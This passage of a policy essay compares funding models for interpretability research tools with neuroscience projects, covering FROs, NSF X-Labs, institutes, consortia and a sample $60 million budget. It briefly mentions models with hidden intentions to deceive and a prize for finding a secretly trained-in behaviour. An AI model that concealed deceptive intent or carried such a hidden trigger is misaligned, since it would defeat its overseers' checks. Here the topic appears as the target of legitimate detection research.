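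The memo doesn't specify an amount of funding and says little about who would maintain the tools. Bau and colleagues were more specific when they asked the government to keep funding projects like NDIF. Whether NSF renews NDIF's grant in 2028 may matter more to outside researchers than anything in the first round of AI Forge.

### How the amounts compare with neuroscience

The table puts several projects from both fields on a yearly basis.

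| Project | Total | Average per year | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels, first version | $5.5 million for a planned 38 months | $1.7 million | Imec and three research centres |
| Allen Brain Observatory | Varies with number of years | About $24 million | About 100 staff |
| BRAIN, full team grant | About $14.5 million over 5 years | $2.9 million | Several laboratories |
| NDIF | $9 million over 4 years | $2.25 million | Northeastern University, with NCSA |
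| Neuronpedia, early 2024 budget | $250,000 for 1 year | $250,000 | One full-time engineer |
| Schmidt Sciences, one project | $300,000 to $1 million over 1 to 3 years | $100,000 to $1 million | Universities and nonprofits |
| AI Forge, one first-round project | Up to $1.5 million for 1 year | Up to $1.5 million | A university-led team |

NDIF gets more per year than the four charities planned to spend on the first Neuropixels probe, but about three-quarters as much as a typical BRAIN team. The NIH paid for 22 such teams, while interpretability has one NDIF. One year of the Allen Brain Observatory cost 96 times Lin's 2024 budget for Neuronpedia.

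That last comparison is somewhat unfair. Most of the Observatory's staff produced data from live mice, while interpretability researchers can record a model's activations overnight on one machine. They need fewer people to collect the same amount of data, so their shared projects should cost less.

The table also leaves out what AI companies spend, which is probably a large share of the total. The computing alone for the first Gemma Scope would have cost an outsider about as much as Lin wanted for a whole year, and Google DeepMind also paid the researchers. Neuroscience has had no comparable source of free data from industry. But its funders don't have to compete with AI companies for engineers, so a dollar of salary probably buys more work there.

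Some of the neuroscience figures are also too low. The $5.5 million for Neuropixels is in 2013 dollars and excludes several million more for testing and refinement. A fairer comparison would use the share of each field's total spending that goes to shared tools, but AI companies generally don't publish what their interpretability teams cost.

The totals therefore can't show that interpretability's tools as a whole are short of money. The case for funding the smallest teams is stronger, because they need so little. Even the $500,000 a year that Lin considered ideal in 2024 is only a third of what a single first-round AI Forge project could receive. That $500,000 could add one or two engineers to a team of two or three, which would let the team keep up with bug reports while someone is on holiday.

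## Which way of organising the work fits which bottleneck?

The main bottlenecks in interpretability are reliable software, computing power for work on large models, access to closed models, agreed tests, and replication, in which a second group repeats a result to see whether it holds. An organisation that supplies one of these may do nothing for the others. For example, an extra $500,000 a year would help Neuronpedia a great deal, but it would not let anyone look inside a closed model.

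### Five questions for a funder

Neuroscience's successes and failures suggest asking of any shared project whether researchers agree on what to build, whether they can measure if it works, how long it will stay useful, who will maintain it, and who decides what it does. The Neuropixels project had good answers to most of these questions from the start. The Human Brain Project's simulation had no agreed target and no clear test of success, and three people set its agenda.

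| Bottleneck | Is the target agreed? | Can success be measured? | How long will the product last? | Who could maintain it? | Who should set the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable software | Mostly | Yes, by accuracy and speed | Years for hook-point names, months for support of a given model | Paid engineers | Users |
| Computing on large models | Mostly | Yes, by hours used and waiting times | A few years for GPUs, months for the leading models | A computing service | Users, with rules for sharing time |
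| Access to closed models | No | Yes, by the outside experiments that a company runs | As long as the company agrees | The company | Outside researchers, within agreed limits |
| Agreed tests | No | Partly | Perhaps a year or two | Paid staff who can retire bad tests | Researchers with competing methods |
| Replication | Yes, for a particular claim | Yes | Years, though the models will date | Several laboratories | People who did not make the claim |

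These are rough judgements. For example, the "year or two" for tests is based on how soon Chanin found serious faults in SAEBench. But the answers differ enough between rows that one kind of organisation is unlikely to suit them all.

### How a focused research organisation works

The focused research organisation (FRO) started as an idea for neuroscience. According to the MIT Media Lab, it came out of conversations among researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory who were mostly trying to map the brain. They wanted to build things that were too big for one academic laboratory and not profitable enough for a company.

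Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, asked the US government to start 16 FROs over four years for about $1 billion. Each would have $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years. They put each FRO's budget at roughly ten times a typical academic grant and close to the $55 million cost of the Allen Institute's mouse brain atlas.

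Under their plan, an FRO would have a chief executive and full-time staff and be independent of any university. It would work on one tool, dataset or process that makes later research much cheaper or faster, with numerical targets where possible. They suggested that a single programme manager could choose the projects instead of a committee, because committees tend to avoid ideas that divide opinion.

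An FRO also has to close. Rodriques and Marblestone feared that a permanent organisation would drift from its purpose, so they would allow a renewal only in exceptional cases. In its last years, the team would hand its product to a company, a larger public project or an organisation set up to host it. Rodriques now thinks a term of three or seven years can be fine if the work requires it.

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to start focused research organizations with private money. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* describes what they learned. They looked for projects that 10 to 30 people could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. They also ask each team to plan early for a future as a permanent foundation, a state-supported service or a business.

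Setting milestones was harder than expected. At first, many proposals copied DARPA's practice of fixing numerical goals years ahead, but the teams could not predict the right goals that far ahead. Convergent now advises teams to keep one long-term aim, decide beforehand what would make them abandon the project, and revise their short-term goals several times a year. Raising more money halfway through is also difficult, so Convergent tries to raise as much as possible at the start.

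### The record so far

Convergent Research's *Get involved* reports almost $400 million in funding from more than 30 donors and institutions since 2021. Convergent has launched ten FROs, so they received an average of about $40 million each if nearly all the money went to them. A press release on Bolsamania describes two more, which Convergent launched in Britain with the research agency ARIA.

Some of the technical results are impressive. One FRO has made a method for measuring proteins 27 times more cost-effective, Marblestone says in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. E11 Bio's cheaper way to map brains is promising, but nobody has yet used it to map a whole mouse brain.

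Forest Neurotech, an FRO that uses ultrasound to study the brain, offers an example of a ".com" ending. SiliconANGLE (2026) traces the brain-computer interface company Merge Labs to an internal project there. Merge raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), far more than a charity would normally give an FRO. But investors will expect Merge to make money, and Convergent's promise that academics and nonprofits can use FRO inventions freely covers only what the FRO invented.

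The Lean FRO is a closer comparison for interpretability because it makes software. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. The Lean FRO started in 2023 with a five-year mission and money from three philanthropic donors. Mathematicians were already using Lean, so the team had a fairly clear idea of what its users needed. The FRO later planned to become a foundation like those that support the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. If it keeps to five years, it has until July 2028 to find permanent funding, which is the hardest part for a free tool.

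Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who run or promote FROs, and most of the first teams have not finished. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment". It is too early to say whether FROs do better than ordinary grants of the same size, or what happens to their tools ten years later.

### What an interpretability FRO could build

Convergent Research tells applicants not to propose a better-funded version of their laboratory's existing work, a group of brilliant people with separate ideas, or a direct attempt to solve a field's biggest intellectual problem. This advice rules out an FRO to "explain how language models think". An FRO to make the definitive dictionary of features would have a more specific product, but many researchers doubt that such a dictionary is the right thing to build.

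A faster library for recording activations has an agreed target, but very small teams have already built several. Convergent says that if another kind of organisation can do a project without seriously changing its aims, that organisation probably should do it.

A better candidate is software that lets outsiders run experiments inside a closed model without seeing its weights. Making it secure would take a lot of engineering and produce few papers, and an AI company has little reason to build it for everyone else. The team could judge success by hiring security experts to try to steal planted secrets, and by measuring how much the protections slow experiments.

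The obvious risk is that no company would install it, so a funder should get a written commitment from at least one before paying for the full project, as the Neuropixels partners had imec's agreement to make the probe.

### NSF's Tech Labs become X-Labs

The US government has begun to copy the model. In December 2025 NSF announced Tech Labs, a pilot worth up to $1 billion to create independent research organisations. In May 2026 NSF renamed it X-Labs and raised the amount to $1.5 billion over ten years.

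The name "X-Labs" comes from *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a proposal by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. X-Labs would receive $10 million to $50 million a year in flexible grants. One type would pay for focused research organisations (FROs), another for open-ended institutes like Janelia, and a third for organisations that find and support promising teams.

According to *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), teams selected for NSF's version first get up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. Those that pass a review get $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and can get the same again after another review. A team that completes both multi-year phases would therefore receive between $40 million and $300 million for them. NSF's $1.5 billion could pay for five teams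 at the top of this range or about 37 at the bottom.

None of the five X-Labs topics for 2026 is interpretability. The first two were scientific instruments and quantum systems, and in September NSF added AI for physical systems and two others. It also asked for suggestions for further topics, so interpretability researchers could propose their field. As of late November, NSF had named no winners on its X-Labs page, although the first planning awards were due to start in December. When Rock-Torcivia wrote in July, NSF had not published the criteria for moving to the second stage, and its answers about who would own inventions were vague.

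The programme would suit free research tools poorly even if it covered the right topic. NSF wants X-Labs to develop "commercially viable platforms" that private investors can take over, not just papers and datasets. A library of hook points is unlikely to become such a platform. Rodriques, by contrast, told the Federation that government money for FROs would add most where the work is open source or far from commercial use, because companies already do the rest. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea also can't hold senior positions in an X-Lab, so some interpretability researchers couldn't lead one.

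Universities may be reluctant too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* warns that academics who need papers for promotion may stay away from the new labs. It suggests letting doctoral students work full time in the labs while their universities still receive the tuition.

### The case for a billion-dollar institute

The former manager of MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, wants something much larger than an FRO. The manager's essay in The Transmitter proposes a private institute for the science of intelligence, with at least $1 billion to start. The institute would employ hundreds of researchers at several sites, fund large projects by outside teams and start companies. It would promote scientists for the impact of their work rather than their number of papers. The manager thinks it could support itself within ten years.

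The main evidence for that last claim is the 12 companies that came out of MICrONS. They raised $170 million from investors, and sales and stock listings have brought in $350 million, but this money did not go to the programme. If an institute had owned 10 per cent of every company, its share of the $350 million would have been $35 million. An institute that spent $1 billion over ten years would spend that in about four months. It would need much larger stakes, or one or two extremely successful companies, to cover its costs.

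Part of the argument applies to interpretability. Investors have put far more money into Goodfire than the government has put into NDIF, so a few spin-outs might be worth a lot. A permanent institute could also offer engineers a career, keep them employed between grants and negotiate with AI companies for years at a time, all of which are hard for a professor with a three-year grant.

But the case for such a large institute is weaker than in neuroscience. Interpretability researchers don't have to care for animals, so they need far fewer people to collect data. At $100 million a year, the institute would have more than 40 times NDIF's annual grant, and its leaders would have to decide which theory of model internals should get most of the money. If the institute succeeded at founding companies, its best tools might become products that competitors can't use. Even with $1 billion, the institute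 could not make an AI company open its models.

A small institute avoids much of this. If it had a $100 million endowment and spent 4 per cent of it a year, it could employ 16 people at $250,000 each more or less permanently. This would suit the upkeep of software and tests very well. The main objection is that a permanent institute is hard to redirect or close, so its founders should make it responsible for tools that many methods need rather than for one method.

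### An open platform with paid engineers

If the bottleneck is reliable software, an open platform with a small paid team probably has the best chance. Users know which models they need and can write much of the code themselves, as they already do for several libraries. The paid engineers would check these contributions, keep hook-point names consistent, compare activations with those of the developer's own model, and fix whatever an update breaks.

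The platform is hard to fund because everybody can use it without paying. A funder may not notice how much work depends on it until the engineers have left. Charging academic users would solve this problem but keep some of them away, including the students most likely to become contributors. It might be better for several funders to pay on different schedules, so that no single decision could end the project.

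### A consortium to repeat results

A consortium makes more sense for replication than for building tools. Suppose five laboratories receive the same published claim about how a model does arithmetic, with the exact weights and prompts. Each chooses its own analysis without seeing the others', and then they compare answers. If four find the same mechanism, the consortium can look for it in a second model. If all five find different mechanisms, the original explanation probably depended on the choice of analysis.

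The International Brain Laboratory used much the same logic to test its recordings, but an interpretability version of the test should take weeks instead of years. Members with competing methods could also design the field's tests together. They would have good reason to point out each other's unfair comparisons, as Jørgensen and Hansen did with AxBench.

A replication consortium needs paid staff, because few people build a career by repeating other people's work, and members working in their spare time will drop out when they have their own papers to finish. It also has to choose which claims to check. A rule such as "test the ten most-used results each year" would at least stop members from choosing only easy results or their rivals' results.

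### An observatory for models too large or too secret to share

NDIF already works somewhat like OpenScope, the Allen Institute's programme for outside experiments, but with software in place of most of the staff. Both let many people use expensive equipment without buying and operating it themselves. This is probably the cheapest arrangement for computing on large models.

The same form could give outsiders some access to closed models, which none of the others can do by itself. The company would keep the weights and return results, as Bau and colleagues proposed. But it would decide which experiments to run, and it might refuse the ones most likely to embarrass it. A contract would have to set a minimum number of experiments, list acceptable reasons for refusal and guarantee the right to publish. An independent panel could judge disputes, though it would need to see enough of the system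 to tell whether the company's objections were genuine.

### Leaving it to companies, or offering them prizes

AI companies have the strongest models, the most computing power and many of the best-paid engineers. They already produce resources that no university could afford, such as Gemma Scope 2. A charity could reasonably conclude that its few million dollars would make little difference here and fund something companies neglect instead.

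However, companies study the questions that matter to them and can stop sharing whenever they like. They are also poor judges of their own products. If a company reports that its latest model has no hidden intention to deceive, outsiders will want independent evidence.

IFP suggests using government money to steer companies and universities without choosing between them. It calls for an effort comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project, but concedes that researchers don't agree on which methods will work, so it prefers prizes and promises to buy a technology that meets set criteria. Many teams could then try different approaches, and the government would pay only for success.

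Prizes are a sensible response to disagreement about methods, but somebody still has to write the criteria. A 2025 prize for the best score on SAEBench might have rewarded SAEs for doing well on measures that Chanin now recommends dropping. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to work for a year without pay, and they don't cover upkeep after the award. They would work better for a narrow problem with a known answer, such as finding a behaviour that the organisers have secretly trained into a model.

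### When AI agents write much of the code

The argument for paying engineers depends on how much of their work AI agents can take over. The Lean FRO has already changed its plans because of AI agents. Its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 covers six months instead of a year because the field is moving so fast. The team has also decided not to work on a debugger, although users often ask for one. AI agents are already very good at finding bugs and suggesting fixes, so the team expects a debugger to matter less every month.

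It is putting more effort into checking. New commands will let any user recheck a proof with several independently written programs. In one of its projects, mathematicians choose what to prove, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers assess them against public rules. Another project is a register of which results Lean has verified and exactly what each one states. As proofs become easy to produce, people need a reliable way to find out which ones they can trust and what they prove.

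Interpretability researchers have nothing like Lean's proof checker. They can test whether a new library returns the same activations as the original model, and agents can run such tests unattended. But no program can confirm that a feature's label is right or that the model normally uses a proposed circuit. If agents produce a thousand plausible explanations a day, the shortage of good tests will become more serious.

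A simple example shows why the saving on software could be smaller than it looks. Suppose an engineer who costs $250,000 a year spends six months writing a library and then a quarter of their time maintaining it for five years:

writing + upkeep = $125,000 + $312,500 = $437,500

If agents reduce the cost of writing by 90 per cent, the total falls by only about a quarter, to $325,000. If they also halve the cost of upkeep, it falls to about $169,000. The second case is plausible, since agents can fix bugs and add support for new models. People would still have to decide what "attention output" should mean in an unfamiliar architecture and take responsibility when a mistake affects other people's papers.

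Agents will probably increase the demand for computing. A researcher who used to spend a day coding one experiment can now run dozens, and each needs GPU time. Agents also don't give researchers access to closed models, and may make companies more cautious about granting it by producing more experiments than their staff can check.

This weakens the case for a large grant to write new software, especially for a five-year FRO whose only product is a library. The money would do more if it paid for shared computing, better tests and a few experienced people to decide what goes into the common tools.

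### An illustration with $60 million

Suppose a funder has $60 million to spend over five years. This example assumes that each staff member costs $250,000 a year, including overhead, and that a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory costs $3 an hour and runs all the time. Over five years, one person then costs $1.25 million and one GPU about $131,000. The division of the budget below is also an assumption.

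| Part | Staff | GPUs | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform with paid engineers | 12 | 16 | $17.1 million |
| Shared computing for open-weight models | 6 | 80 | $18.0 million |
| Consortium for replication and tests | 8 | 16 | $12.1 million |
| Observatory for a closed model | 3 | 24 | $6.9 million |
| Short projects on new ideas | Varies | Varies | $5.9 million |
| Total | 29, plus short projects | 136, plus short projects | $60.0 million |

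The overall cost is realistic for an FRO. The midpoints of Marblestone and Gamick's ranges are $35 million for 20 people over five years, or $350,000 per person per year, including equipment. The first four parts of this budget come to about $373,000 on the same basis.

The 12 engineers would maintain several libraries and Neuronpedia rather than a single new product. The 80 shared GPUs could hold three copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, with some memory left for experiments, and could replace NDIF's GPUs if NSF doesn't renew NDIF's grant in 2028. The budget doesn't include a full FRO because even a cheap one would take a third of the money. But Convergent says $1 million or more can support a founding team while it tests an idea and writes a proposal, so the remaining $5.9 million could pay for a few such attempts, including one for the secure software for closed models.

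Several of the assumptions could easily be wrong. If good engineers cost $500,000 a year, the 29 staff alone would cost $72.5 million over five years. The funder would have to cut nearly half the positions or find universities and companies willing to lend people. The consortium would be least affected, because its members' universities might pay part of their salaries.

If NSF renewed NDIF's grant and bought it much better hardware, the $10.5 million for shared GPUs would be largely wasted. That money could instead pay for eight more people, who would be most useful working on tests and replication. If cheap, reliable AI maintenance let four engineers do the work of 12, the $10 million saved would buy 76 more GPUs for five years, and shared computing would take almost half of the budget.

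Agreement about what to build would change the division of funding most. If researchers with different theories all wanted the same dataset and had a trustworthy way to check it, spending $20 million to $50 million on an FRO could be justified. Most of the money would have to come from the budgets for the platform and shared computing, since the budget for short projects could cover only a small part of it.

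The observatory can't go ahead unless a company agrees to take part. If none has agreed by the end of the first year, the funder should move what remains of the $6.9 million to open-weight models. If a company offers its best model, lets outsiders choose the questions and pays for the GPUs, the observatory should probably become the largest item in the budget.
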